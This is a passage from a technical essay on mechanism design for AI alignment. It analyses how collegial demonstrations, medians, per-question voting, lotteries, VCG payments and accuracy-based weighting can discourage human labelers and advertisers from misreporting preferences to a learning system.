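Someone with rewards 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 would lie in an ordinary vote, since 0.4 is more than 1/3. With $\beta = 1$, she gets 0.833 from honesty and 0.8 from lying, so she stays honest. If all possible reward functions are equally likely, the share for which lying can pay is

$$\frac{1}{3(1+2\beta)}.$$

This gives the two figures in the December paper, 1/3 when $\beta$ is 0 and 1/9 when $\beta$ is 1. When $\beta$ is 10, the share is 1/63. It never reaches zero because some people are always nearly indifferent.

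Fickinger and colleagues' July 2020 paper gave 1/9 as the share of reward functions that people can exploit by announcing a vote but not by demonstrating. By the calculation above, that share is 1/3 − 1/9, or 2/9, and 1/9 is the share that people can still exploit by demonstrating. The December wording is correct.

The team also varied $\beta$ in a simulated grid, where one person was always honest and the other chose the path that benefited her most. Above a $\beta$ of about 100, honesty became her best choice, and the robot's path brought the two people significantly more welfare. The program that searches for her best path uses the least-squares method described earlier, which penalises the squared distance from her target features instead of calculating what the robot's path is worth to her. Missing the target by 5 steps counts as 25 and missing it by 20 counts as 400, so the critical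 $\beta$ depends on the path's length and the units of measurement. It therefore doesn't mean that people must care a hundred times as much about their own work as about the robot's.

### Taking turns at the controls

The robot in the ten-hour example was easy to mislead because it looked only at the first hour. A designer can make lying less worthwhile by requiring a person to keep it up. Fickinger and colleagues studied this in July 2020 with the bandit from the section on disagreement. Each person makes $T$ pulls and keeps the reward from each, and then the robot pulls an arm once for the whole group.

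Suppose her favourite arm is worth 0.5 to her and her second favourite 0.4. Every false pull costs her at least 0.1, and the robot's single pull can't be worth more than 0.5 to her. So more than five false pulls can never pay, however many turns she has. In general, if $R^*$ is the value of her favourite arm and $\Delta$ is the gap to the next best, she won't be honest in less than a share $s$ of her turns if

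$$T > \frac{R^*}{(1-s)\,\Delta}.$$

With more than 50 turns, at least 90% of her pulls will be honest.

A few false pulls don't matter if the robot counts only each person's most frequent arm as her vote. To change her vote, she would have to pull a false arm at least as often as her favourite, so at least half her turns would be false. She would lose at least $T\Delta/2$ by doing this. If $T$ exceeds $2R^*/\Delta$, that loss is more than she can gain. In the example, eleven turns are enough. As $T$ grows without limit, the condition covers people with ever smaller gaps $\Delta$.

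The calculation counts only her own pulls and the robot's, but in this model people can also see what the others pulled and may react to it. If someone promises to pull her favourite arm in return for a false pull, she may do better by lying.

### Getting a full ranking

The arm a person picks most often shows only her favourite. To learn more, Fickinger and colleagues let each person benefit from each option only once. $M$ is now the number of options, and there are $M$ rounds. Each person picks one option per round. If she hasn't picked it before, the robot carries it out, she gets the reward, and the option's score rises by 1 in the first round, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on. If she repeats an earlier pick, nothing happens.

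After each round, the robot has a $1 - 2^{-1/M}$ chance of stopping and choosing an option for the group completely at random. With ten options, this chance is about 7%. The robot has an even chance of completing all $M$ rounds without stopping. If it does, it draws an option with probability proportional to the option's score.

Because the process may stop at any time and people prefer rewards sooner, the demonstrator has a reason to take her favourite option first, then her second favourite, and so on. The robot can learn her ranking from the order of her picks.

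The final choice uses the same lottery as the *harmonic rule* that Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021) describe in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*. Half the time, the lottery picks an option uniformly at random. The other half, it picks each option with probability proportional to its score. If each person's rewards add up to 1, the distortion is at most of order $\sqrt{M \log M}$. Suppose there are $N$ people and the best option has a total reward of $W$. A uniformly random choice gives the group $N/M$ on average, so the whole lottery gives at least $N/(2M)$ on average.

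For the other half, consider a person who ranks the best option in place $\ell$. She values it at no more than $1/\ell$, since at least $\ell$ options are worth that much to her and all her rewards add up to 1. Her contribution to its score is exactly $1/\ell$, so its total score is at least $W$. All the scores together add up to $N H_M$, where $H_M = 1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1M$ grows like the logarithm of $M$. The draw therefore picks the best option with a probability of at least $W/(N H_M)$, which contributes at least $W^2/(2N H_M)$. Dividing $W$ by each contribution gives

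$$\text{distortion} \le \frac{2MW}{N} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{distortion} \le \frac{2N H_M}{W}.$$

The product of these two bounds is $4MH_M$, so the smaller one is at most $2\sqrt{M H_M}$. With 100 options, this guarantees the group about 1/46 of the best possible total, compared with 1/100 for a purely random choice. With 10,000 options, it guarantees about 1/626.

This result doesn't depend on demonstrations having consequences. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022), in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, report that the harmonic rule is strategyproof even when people simply submit rankings, and that no strategyproof rule based on rankings has distortion of a lower order when rewards are scaled the same way. If the rule need not be strategyproof, the best possible order is $\sqrt{M}$. Shared control adds a way to get the rankings from people's work.

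The procedure as written also lets a person gain by repeating a pick, which can happen because a repeated pick adds nothing to any score. Suppose two people choose among a, b and c. The first values only a, and the second ranks them b, c, a. If the first picks a, b and c in turn, the final draw selects a with a probability of 4/11, or 36%. If she picks a three times, b and c get no points from her, and the probability rises to 8/17, or 47%. She loses nothing, since b and c are worthless to her. The designer can prevent this by requiring a new option in every round.

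### When the machine matters more than the demonstration

Collegial mechanisms depend on how much people care about their own work compared with the machine's later actions. In the July 2020 model, this weight, $\beta$, rises with the number of demonstrations a person gives and falls with the number of times the robot acts afterwards. If a person demonstrates for one day, the machine then makes equally important choices for her every day for ten years, and all days count the same, $\beta$ is about 1/3,650. That is far below the threshold for whole-number rewards, which is at least 1 even in a task with a single action.

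A more powerful machine makes the problem worse, because it can do things for her that she cannot achieve in a demonstration. If its best action is worth a thousand times as much to her as anything she can do herself, the stakes of the demonstration must also rise a thousandfold.

The designer can let people control the machine for longer, but this defeats much of the machine's purpose. In the bandit example, honesty required each person to take more than ten turns before the robot made one pull. If the robot is to pull the arm $K$ times, a lie can gain $K$ times as much, so each person needs more than $10K$ turns. With three people, humans would have to control the robot in more than 30 of every 31 rounds, and each would use her rounds for her own favourite instead of the group's best option.

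High stakes also don't make demonstrations more informative. Two people who each honestly demonstrate a favourite can still fail to reveal the compromise that would serve them best together. A person who cares mainly about the items she makes herself has less reason to teach the machine. In the paperclip game of the first section, the human teaches by making one of each item when $t$, her value for a paperclip, is between about 0.446 and 0.554. If her own two items counted a hundred times as much, she would do so only between 0.483 and 0.517. Someone with $t = 0.47$ would then make two staples and get 90 more from the machine, worth 47.7 to her, instead of making one of each and getting a mixed batch worth 50.

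The stakes may also differ from person to person. Fickinger and colleagues use a single $\beta$ for everyone, but a gardener who lives on what she grows loses far more by planting the wrong crop than a hobbyist does. The hobbyist has less to lose by lying, so the machine may end up serving her at the other gardener's expense. Fickinger and colleagues raise a similar objection to voting systems in which people pay to express strong preferences, because willingness to pay is a poor measure of utility when wealth is unequal.

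The idea is older than its use in machine learning. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) traces economists' work on costly misreporting back to 1989. It also credits Kephart and Conitzer with finding conditions on the costs under which a designer loses nothing by considering only honest reports. These conditions matter because the revelation principle, discussed in the previous section, replaces people's actions with a report to a program, which removes the cost of misreporting that kept them honest.

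No later work appears to have extended the collegial mechanism or tested it with real people. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites Fickinger and colleagues while criticising the goal of adding up many people's preferences, and argues that machines should follow norms that people can agree on. This objection would apply even if everyone were honest. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that labelers care only about the final policy, which amounts to setting $\beta$ to zero.

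That assumption fits the way developers usually train chatbots. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, the data typically consist of pairwise comparisons. A labeler who picks the worse answer doesn't have to use it, so the collegial mechanism can't keep her honest. It might keep people honest if developers learned from the answers they choose for their own work, where a bad choice would make that work worse.

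## Can medians, separate votes or lotteries keep reports honest?

The thermostat that averaged three people's requests let the person who wanted 25 degrees get it by asking for 37. Suppose it uses the *median* instead, the request with as many others above it as below. With requests of 18, 20 and 25, it sets the room to 20. If the third person asks for 37, or anything else above 20, the median is still 20. She can change the result only by asking for less than 20, which would make the room colder. Likewise, the person who wants 18 can only make it warmer, and the one who wants 20 already has it. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for all three.

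This rule has no dictator, can produce any temperature and doesn't use chance. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule it out, because the theorem assumes that people may rank the options in any order. Here each person has a favourite temperature and likes other temperatures less the further they are from it in either direction, which economists call *single-peaked* preferences. These don't have to be symmetrical, so someone may mind two degrees of cold more than five of heat. When preferences aren't single-peaked, lying can help. If the third person liked 25 best, 18 next and 20 least, an honest request would get her 20, but a request for 15 would get her 18.

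In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin worked out which other rules keep people honest in this setting. The designer can add fixed requests, one fewer than the number of people, and take the median of all the requests, real and fixed. With fixed requests at 22 and 24, the three people get 22 degrees. With both fixed requests at the bottom of the dial, they get the lowest real request, 18. Moulin proved that these are the only strategyproof rules that use only people's favourite points, treat everyone alike and never choose a temperature that everybody would want to move in the same direction.

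The median is unaffected by how far away the outlying requests are. Whether this leaves the group worse off depends on how discomfort grows with distance from the temperature each person wants. If it grows in proportion to the distance, the three people suffer a total of 7 units at the median and 8 at the average of 21 degrees, so the median is also better for the group. If it grows with the square of the distance, they suffer 29 at the median and 26 at the average.

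### A median for labelers

A chatbot's answers differ in many respects at once, so a labeler's preferences consist of a weight for each of several features. Kleine Buening and colleagues take the median of the labelers' weights separately for each feature. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (the last word stands for maximum likelihood estimates), needs a record of who made each comparison. It works as follows:

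1. For each labeler, find the weights that make her choices most probable.
2. Around this estimate, mark out the range of weights that her choices can't rule out. The range shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons she made.
3. Pick one set of weights from every labeler's range and take the median for each feature. Do this for all possible picks and collect the medians.
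4. For each policy the machine could follow, find its expected reward under the least favourable medians in the collection.
5. Choose the policy whose worst-case reward is highest.

Suppose three labelers have estimated weights of 0.6, 0.1 and −0.5 on humour, and each estimate may be off by 0.3. The median could then be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.4. If the machine can set humour anywhere from −1 to 1, it chooses zero, because the median could be positive or negative and any other setting might do harm. With more data, the possible error might fall to 0.05. The median would then lie between 0.05 and 0.15, so the machine would set humour to 1.

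Taking medians feature by feature doesn't guarantee honesty by itself. Consider again the two answers from the section on misreporting, $a$ with 1/2 each of detail and humour, and $b$ with 3/4 of detail and no humour. Three labelers have these weights:

| Labeler | Weight on detail | Weight on humour | Value of $a$ | Value of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0 |
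| Cat | 2 | 0.8 | 1.40 | 1.50 |
| Median or total | 1 (median) | 0.8 (median) | 2.45 (total) | 2.25 (total) |

With the median weights of 1 and 0.8, the machine values $a$ at 0.9 and $b$ at 0.75, so it picks $a$. If Ann claims a weight of 2 on detail, the median for detail rises to 2. The machine then values $a$ at 1.4 and $b$ at 1.5 and picks $b$, which Ann prefers. Her lie works because the machine can get more detail only by giving up humour, so its choice depends on the size of each median.

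Kleine Buening and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the machine can set every feature independently, so that the achievable combinations of average features fill a box. In the example, the machine could then produce an answer with 3/4 of detail and 1/2 of humour. It turns each feature all the way up if the median weight is positive and all the way down if it is negative, so only the sign of the median matters. (With exact weights, the pessimistic steps make no difference.) A separate majority vote decides each sign. A labeler on the winning side of a vote already has what she wants, and one on the losing side can't change the result by exaggerating, because her vote already counts against the winner.

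This assumption lets the method avoid the $1/k$ bound on welfare. In the elections behind that bound, each answer has its own feature, and choosing one answer means giving up the others. A box rules out such conflicts, but real chatbots face many of them, since a more detailed answer is usually longer and a more cautious one is often less direct. The further a developer's features are from independent, the less the honesty guarantee applies.

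### How much can a labeler still gain?

Even with independent features, a labeler may gain a little by misreporting, because the machine has to estimate her weights. In the humour example with errors of 0.3, the labeler whose weight is 0.1 gets no humour, although the median favours it. If she answers as though her weight were 0.8, the median must lie between 0.3 and 0.9, so the machine sets humour to 1 and she gains 0.1. She exaggerates her preference without reversing it, so that it still counts after the pessimistic steps.

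Kleine Buening and colleagues bound this gain. With probability at least $1-\delta$, labeler $i$ can gain at most

$$C\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $k$ the number of labelers and $C$ a constant. Four times as many comparisons per labeler halve the bound. The factor $\kappa_i$ measures how well the pairs she saw cover the things the machine might do. Suppose there are two features, each of which the machine can set between −1 and 1. If the answers she compares typically differ by 1 in both, and the differences are uncorrelated, $\kappa_i$ is about 1.4. If they differ by only 0.1 in humour, it is about 10, because her choices then reveal little about how much she values humour. She can't change $\kappa_i$ herself, since it depends only on the pairs the developer shows her.

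Most guarantees for learning from a fixed dataset require the data to cover only the best policy, because showing that this policy is good is enough. Here the data must cover every policy, because the other labelers may report anything and so could lead the machine to choose any policy. If a labeler's data barely cover the chosen policy, estimation errors there may let her gain by misreporting. A developer who only needs honesty to be an approximate equilibrium can assume that the others are honest too, so the data need to cover only the policy the machine would choose if everyone told the truth.

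The constant $C$ grows with the largest reward an answer can have, because someone who feels strongly picks the same answer nearly every time, and her choices no longer show how strongly she feels. If the largest possible reward rises from 1 to 5, $C$ becomes about 30 times as large, and the developer would need nearly 900 times as many comparisons to restore the same guarantee. The guarantee is an upper bound, so the true gain from misreporting may be much smaller.

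### When the median picks the wrong side

The paper also claims that the method approaches the best possible social welfare. If everyone is honest, it limits the average loss per labeler to

$$C_1\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} \;+\; C_2\,k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $\kappa^*$ measures how well the data cover the best policy, using the labeler whose data cover it worst. The left term is meant to capture the difference between the median and the average of the labelers' weights, and it shrinks as the group grows. The right term comes from estimation error. Because of its factor $k$, each labeler must make four times as many comparisons to keep this term from growing when the group doubles. This factor is probably too pessimistic, because if every estimated weight is off by at most 0.1, the median is also off by at most 0.1, however many labelers there are.

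The left-hand term has a more serious problem. Take one feature that the machine can set between −1 and 1, and three labelers with weights +10, −1 and −1. Setting the feature to 1 gives them a total reward of 8. But the median weight is −1, so the machine sets the feature to −1 and the total is −8. A larger group doesn't help, because among 3,000 labelers in the same proportions, the median is still −1 and the average is still about 2.7.

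The bound relies on a lemma that the median of a large sample approaches its average for any *sub-Gaussian* population, one whose extreme values are at least about as rare as in a bell curve. Every population with bounded weights qualifies, including this one, so the lemma can't be right as stated. Its proof correctly shows that the median is unlikely to lie very far from the average, relative to the spread of the weights. But it then applies the same reasoning to small distances, where it fails because more than half the population may lie on one side of the average.

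Learning can still converge to the best policy when the median differs from the average. If the machine can set features independently, the two only need to have the same sign for each feature. With weights of +10, +1 and −2, the median is 1 and the average is 3, so the machine turns the feature up under either. If the signs differ, the average loss per labeler is twice the size of the average weight, or about 5.3 in the failing example.

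The median never differs from the average by more than one standard deviation, a common measure of spread. So if the average weight on a feature is larger in magnitude than the standard deviation, the median and the average must have the same sign. The risk of opposite signs is greatest for features that most people mildly dislike and a few badly need, such as information about the Pell Grant in the earlier example, because the median then repeats the majority's mistake.

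### Voting on each question

Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid the need for independent features by holding a vote on each question that users will ask, instead of on each feature. In their framework, every question offers two answers, and a person's reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. They summarise everything a model does in an *impact vector*:

$$\psi = \text{average over questions of } \left(p-\tfrac12\right)\times\left(\text{features of first answer}-\text{features of second}\right),$$

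where $p$ is the probability that the model gives the first answer. Multiplying each entry of $\psi$ by a person's weight for that feature and adding up the results gives her *welfare*, the reward she expects beyond what she would get from a model that flipped coins.

Suppose half of all questions offer two answers that differ by 1 in detail, and the other half offer two that differ by 1 in humour. A model that picks the more detailed answer 90% of the time and the funnier one 30% of the time has the impact $(0.2, -0.1)$. Someone with weights of 3 on detail and 1 on humour gains 0.5 from it. Someone with weights of 1 and 2 gains nothing, because the loss in humour cancels the gain in detail.

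A rule is strategyproof exactly when it gives each person her favourite item from a menu that only the *other* people's reports determine. Her report can't change the menu, so lying can't get her anything she likes more. Suppose three people share a thermostat set to the median of their requests. Two ask for 18 and 20 degrees, and the third wants 25. Her menu runs from 18 to 20 degrees, and she gets 20, the closest to 25. If the thermostat used the average instead, with no limits on requests, her menu would contain every temperature. But an honest request would get her 21 degrees even though 25 is on the menu, so she would have a reason to lie.

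The voting method uses a person's reported weights only to work out which answer she would choose for each question. More votes for an answer must never make it less likely, and an answer with everyone's vote must win. Within these limits, the designer can use a simple majority, require two thirds, or give each answer a probability equal to its share of the votes. Honesty is a dominant strategy because each vote can only help the answer it supports, and an honest report votes for the answer she prefers on every question.

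The method requires a person's total reward to be the sum of her rewards from separate questions, so that the answer to one never changes what she wants from another. This restriction keeps Gibbard's theorem from applying, as it did for the robot that divided two hours between the garden and the kitchen.

The framework also assumes the reported weights are known. In practice, a developer has to estimate them from a limited number of comparisons and may assign a hesitant labeler the wrong vote. The labeler could prevent this by answering with more certainty than she feels, so she has the same small incentive to exaggerate that remained with the median. The honesty proof also depends on there being only two possible answers, while a chatbot chooses among a vast number.

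### Drawing a labeler by lot

Choosing each answer with probability equal to its share of the votes has the same effect as drawing a labeler at random for each question and using her answer, a method called random dictatorship. The designer may give some people better odds of being drawn than others, as long as he fixes the odds before anyone reports. People don't need to know the odds, because honesty is best for them whatever the odds are.

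Running such a lottery literally would require a separate model for each labeler, but Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can replace it. If two thirds of the labelers prefer the more detailed answer, the lottery gives that answer two thirds of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, so does a model with a weight of 0.69 on detail. When many questions involve the same features, one model may not match the lottery on every question. But some set of weights always has the same impact vector as the lottery, or one arbitrarily close to it, so each person can expect the same welfare. The proof covers training that adjusts only the weights on fixed features. If training also changes how the model represents answers, the result is an approximation.

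Drawing lots softens the median's worst failure, but it is worse where the median does well:

| Labelers' weights on one feature | Best total | Total under the median | Expected total under the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10, −1, −1 | 8 | −8 | −2.7 |
| +1, +1, −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |

The random dictatorship's $1/k$ guarantee fails when rewards can be negative, which they can be here because welfare is measured relative to coin flips. Suppose one person has weights of 1.1 on detail and 0.4 on humour, and another has −0.9 and −0.6. They disagree about every question in the earlier example, so the lottery is equivalent to flipping a coin for each question and gives them a total welfare of zero. Detailed answers without jokes would give them a positive total. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the lottery can lose nearly all the achievable welfare whatever odds the designer chooses, as long as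 there are at least two independent features and the welfare measure counts more than one person.

They then calculated how much welfare an equal lottery loses for real preferences in four areas. In each, they estimated people's weights from their choices and compared the lottery's welfare with the highest achievable total. The "average majority" below is the share of people on the larger side of a question, averaged over all questions.

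| What people chose between | Features | Average majority | Welfare lost under the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who need a kidney | 5 | 83% | 15.7% |
| Answers from a language model | 15 | 80% | 26.0% |
| Recipients of donated food | 7 | 76% | 31.0% |
| Groups to save in trolley problems | 20 | about 70% | 41.8% |

The lottery leads to smaller losses where people agree more. The losses are also smaller than we would expect from the majorities alone. If every question had mattered equally to the group and the larger side had always been right, an 83% majority would have meant a loss of 34%. This is because the lottery follows the minority 17% of the time, and each such answer cancels out a good one. The actual loss for kidneys is less than half that, so people must have agreed more on the questions that mattered most.

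The figure for trolley problems is the least reliable. When Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the fitted weights on choices they had set aside, the weights correctly predicted 60% of the trolley choices, compared with 88% of the kidney choices. Guessing would get 50%. Errors in the weights can look like disagreement between people, so they may have changed the estimated loss considerably. The food data came from only 19 people. In all four areas, the calculation assumes that people chose honestly, so it estimates the loss from using the lottery but doesn't test whether the lottery would keep people from lying.

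When people's choices were nearly deterministic, welfare varied less from person to person under the lottery than under pooled RLHF or the plain sum. But some of the people who had compared language-model answers did worse under the lottery than under coin flips.

### When nobody records who answered

Voting on each question requires only the number of votes for each answer. If the machine must choose one answer from many, a random dictatorship requires the number of people who like each answer best, and pooled comparisons don't contain that information. Suppose half a population ranks three answers a, b, c and the other half ranks them c, b, a. Every comparison between two answers is then a tie. The same is true if half rank them b, a, c and the other half c, a, b. But a random dictatorship should choose between a and c in the first population and between b and c in the second.

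*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* approximates the lottery using the available information. For each answer, the method finds the rival that does best against it and records the share of people, $u$, who prefer the answer to that rival. People whose favourite is that answer prefer it to every rival, so their share is at most $u$. The method then gives each answer a probability proportional to its $u$.

In the group of five from the earlier sections, three people rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. The values of $u$ are 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C, so the method picks A 60% of the time and B 40%, in proportion to their numbers of supporters. Under the Borda count, A's supporters could make A win by falsely ranking B last. Under this method, the same lie raises C's $u$ to 0.4 and cuts A's probability to 43%.

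In other groups, people who name their favourite honestly can still gain by lying about the answers further down. In the population split between the rankings a, b, c and c, b, a, every $u$ is one half, so each answer has a probability of one third. If a's supporters falsely rank b last, b's probability falls to zero and a's rises to one half. If c is worth nothing to them, they gain from this lie when they value b less than half as much as a.

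The paper limits how far such lies can go. If a share $w$ of the population likes an answer best, they can't raise its probability above

$$\frac{u}{u+1-w}.$$

In the example this is exactly one half. If 1% of people like an answer best and only 2% prefer it to its strongest rival, the limit is about 2%. But if half prefer it, the same 1% might raise its probability to as much as 34%. The guarantee prevents a group from being greatly over-represented only when its favourite is unpopular with everyone else. It also doesn't make honesty a dominant strategy for individuals, which is how the method avoids the impossibility theorems.

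Missing information also limits how proportional any such method can be. With $M$ possible answers, no method that uses only pooled comparisons can guarantee every group more than $2/M$ of its proportional share. With 20 answers, the limit is a tenth of that share. A method that gives every group some share can't always pick the answer that beats each of the others in a majority vote.

The paper tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. On average, a group that misreported could raise its favourite film's probability by 6.1 percentage points under RLHF and by 1.2 under Nash learning. Under a version of the proportional method that slightly favours popular films, the gain was less than 0.1 points. Without that adjustment, each group's favourite received at least 49% of its proportional share, while under RLHF and Nash learning some groups' favourites received none. But people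 preferred the recommended film to a randomly chosen one only 60% of the time, compared with 78% under RLHF. The paper's experiments with language models measured this trade-off between popularity and proportionality, but not the gain from misreporting.

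## Can payments make honest reports worthwhile?

Gibbard's theorem leaves out payments. If people care about money as well as the result, charging each person for the effect of their report on others can make honesty a dominant strategy without making anyone a dictator, however people value the options.

The standard method is the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule*, or VCG, named after three economists who developed it between 1961 and 1973. Each person reports how much money every option is worth to her. The machine picks the option with the highest total, and each person pays what her report costs the others. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, write the payment of person $i$ as

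$$\max_x \sum_{j\neq i} b_j(x) \;-\; \sum_{j\neq i} b_j(x^*),$$

where $b_j(x)$ is the value person $j$ reports for option $x$, and $x^*$ is the winner. This is the most the others could have had without her, minus what they get now. Here is an example with three people:

| Person | Value of a | Value of b | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 15 | 0 | 10 |

Option a wins by 35 to 30. Without person 2, b would have won and the other two would have had 30 between them instead of 15, so she pays 15. Without person 3, the other two would have had 30 instead of 20, so he pays 10. Person 1 could make b win by claiming it is worth 40 to him, but he would pay the 35 that the others lose for an option worth only 30 to him.

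Under VCG, a person's payoff is her true value for the winning option minus her payment. This equals her true value plus the others' reported values, minus an amount that her report can't change. If she reports honestly, the machine chooses the option that maximises this payoff. In the assistance game, nobody gained by lying because the human and the machine shared a single payoff. VCG uses payments to recreate this situation, since each person does best when the total of her true value and the others' reported values is as high as possible.

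### Where does the money go?

In the example, persons 2 and 3 pay a total of 25 for an option worth a total of 35 to them. That money has to leave the group, because sharing it out would give people a reason to lie again. If each person got back a third, person 2 could gain by claiming that a is worth only 16 to her. Option a would still win by 31 to 30 and she would still pay 15, but person 3 would pay 14 instead of 10, which would raise person 2's refund by 1.33.

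The *expected-externality rule*, which economists proposed in 1979, keeps the money in the group. Each person pays the *average* loss that her report would cause the others, given how likely their possible values are. Suppose Ann values option a at 25 or 5 and Ben values option b at 40 or 10, with each value equally likely. Neither values the other's option. If Ann reports 25 instead of 5, a wins whenever Ben's value is 10. Ben then loses 10 half the time, so she pays him 5, whatever he reports. Similarly, Ben pays Ann 12.50 if he reports 40 instead of 10.

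Balancing the budget means that honesty is no longer a dominant strategy. Suppose a is worth 25 to Ann, but she has found out that Ben will report 40. Option b will win whatever she says, so an honest report costs her 5 and gains her nothing. Honesty is still an equilibrium, but only for people whose beliefs match the probabilities the designer used. Some people may also expect to do worse under this rule than if they stayed out.

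### Charging groups that share a language model

A company might train one language model for several hospitals that want slightly different things from it. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, apply VCG to this case. Each group reports its number of members and a reward model, which scores every possible answer. The company then looks for the model $\theta$ with the highest value of

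$$S(\theta) = \sum_i w_i v_i(\theta) - D(\theta).$$

Here $w_i$ is the size of group $i$, $v_i(\theta)$ is the average reward a member gets from the model's answers, and $D(\theta)$ is a penalty for departing from the model the company started with. Group $i$ pays

$$S_{-i}(\theta_{-i}) - S_{-i}(\theta),$$

where $S_{-i}$ leaves out the group's own rewards but keeps the penalty, and $\theta_{-i}$ is the best model without the group.

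If the company charges nothing, a group that likes some answers better than others and rates none of them at zero can always gain by understating the value of its least favourite answer. With the payments, reporting both rewards and size honestly is a dominant strategy, and no honest group pays more than the model is worth to it. Measurement errors weaken the incentive to be honest only slightly. If every recorded reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the reported one, a group can gain at most $2w_i\varepsilon$ by misreporting its rewards. For a group of five with an error of 0.02, that is 0.2 for the whole group.

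Under the usual penalties, any other payment rule that keeps honest reporting a dominant strategy can change a group's payment only by an amount that doesn't depend on that group's own report. So the company can give a poor hospital a fixed discount, but it can't make the discount depend on the preferences the hospital reports.

The main burden is computation, because the company has to train one additional model for each group to find $\theta_{-i}$. Sun and colleagues suggest comparing the final model with versions saved during training, which requires no extra training but no longer strictly guarantees honesty. Alternatively, the company can stop the additional training runs early, which keeps honesty dominant but may leave the company owing a group money.

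An experiment tested the payments on Llama-2 7B, an open language model, with two simulated groups. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. A group that overstated its size or exaggerated its difference from the other got a model it liked better, but its payment rose by more than the improvement was worth to it. Honest reporting was best in every case tested. This confirms that the payments work as calculated for two simple kinds of lie, but the experiment had no human participants who could look for other kinds.

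VCG also requires the machine to find the best option exactly. If training stops at a slightly worse model, a false report might lead it to one that the liar prefers. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) avoids this problem by choosing from a short list. In its mechanism, MOSAIC, a language model writes several candidate replies to a user's question. Advertisers report how much each reply is worth to them, and the machine draws one at random. A reply is more likely to be drawn if advertisers value it highly and if an ordinary model without advertising would be likely to write it.

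Their formula for an advertiser's gain implies that she pays, on average,

$$\tau \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{-i}(y)},$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability of reply $y$, $\pi_{-i}(y)$ is what it would have been without her report, and $\tau$ sets how closely the machine keeps to the ordinary model. Suppose $\tau$ is 1 and a reply that names her brand, worth 2 to her, would have had a 10% chance. Her report raises that to 45%. Her expected reward rises from 0.20 to 0.90, and she pays 0.41. For a fixed list of candidates, this is also what VCG would charge for changing the odds, and the machine can compute it exactly.

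Honest reporting is therefore a dominant strategy, however short the list of candidates is. An advertiser who dislikes every candidate can still end up with a loss, but she would have done no better by staying out if the candidates had been the same. The honesty guarantee doesn't cover the descriptions that advertisers supply to help generate the candidates, so the platform has to check those descriptions for accuracy.

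Soumalias and colleagues ran 1,250 simulations, using 50 questions with two invented advertisers each. When the model that wrote the candidate replies was given information about the advertisers, 20 candidates were enough to come close to the best achievable result. Without that information, its replies hardly ever mentioned the advertisers, and generating more candidates didn't help. The simulated advertisers all reported honestly, so the simulations tested only the quality of the replies. The user reports nothing, and her interests count only through how close the reply is to what the ordinary model would write.

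An and Du's review, which warned about auctions that only appear to make lying unprofitable, describes a related method that does so by design. The designer derives both the choice and the payments from a single convex function, so nobody has to search for profitable lies. An and Du note that this method limits which rules the designer can use.

### Charging labelers

Park and colleagues bring VCG closer to ordinary RLHF. Each labeler reports a probability for every answer, to show how much she likes it, and the machine picks the probabilities $p$ with the smallest total distance from everyone's reports. If $P_j$ is labeler $j$'s report, labeler $i$ pays

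$$\sum_{j\neq i} d(P_j, p) - \min_{q}\sum_{j\neq i} d(P_j, q),$$

where $d$ measures distance. If a labeler's loss is her distance from the result plus her payment, honesty is dominant.

In the shared thermostat example, suppose each person's discomfort is the square of the distance from their preferred temperature. For people who want 18, 20 and 25 degrees, the best temperature is the average, 21. Without the third person, it would be 19. Her request raises the others' total discomfort from 2 to 10, so she pays 8. Adding her own discomfort of 16, her loss is 24. If she asks for 37 to bring the temperature to 25, she has no discomfort but pays 72.

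This works only if she cares as much about the temperature as the formula assumes. If she minds discomfort twice as much as that, she does best to ask for 28. A hired labeler who doesn't care at all would ask for 19, the average of the other two requests, because she then pays nothing. Under the original VCG rule, the labeler could report that no option is worth anything to her. But in this version everyone must state an opinion, and the charge pushes indifferent people to copy the others.

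Labelers normally expect wages, but Park and colleagues suggest that a government could charge them through taxes or a company could do so by adjusting their pay. The researchers didn't test these charges. Their experiments compared ways of learning separate reward models for different labelers.

### Influence as a reward for accuracy

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, think that billing labelers would be complicated, and they offer influence instead of money. In each round, perhaps once a week, every labeler states the probability $q$ that the first of two answers is better. The platform trains on a weighted average of these reports and later learns which answer customers preferred. If $o$ is 1 when they preferred the first answer and 0 when they preferred the second, the platform updates each labeler's weight to

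$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}}\times\left(1-\alpha\times\text{average of }(q-o)^2\right),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how severely it punishes errors. A labeler who believes that the true probability is $p$ expects a squared error of

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2+p(1-p),$$

which is smallest when $q=p$. If she thinks the first answer has a 70% chance, reporting 70% gives an expected error of 0.21, while reporting certainty gives 0.30.

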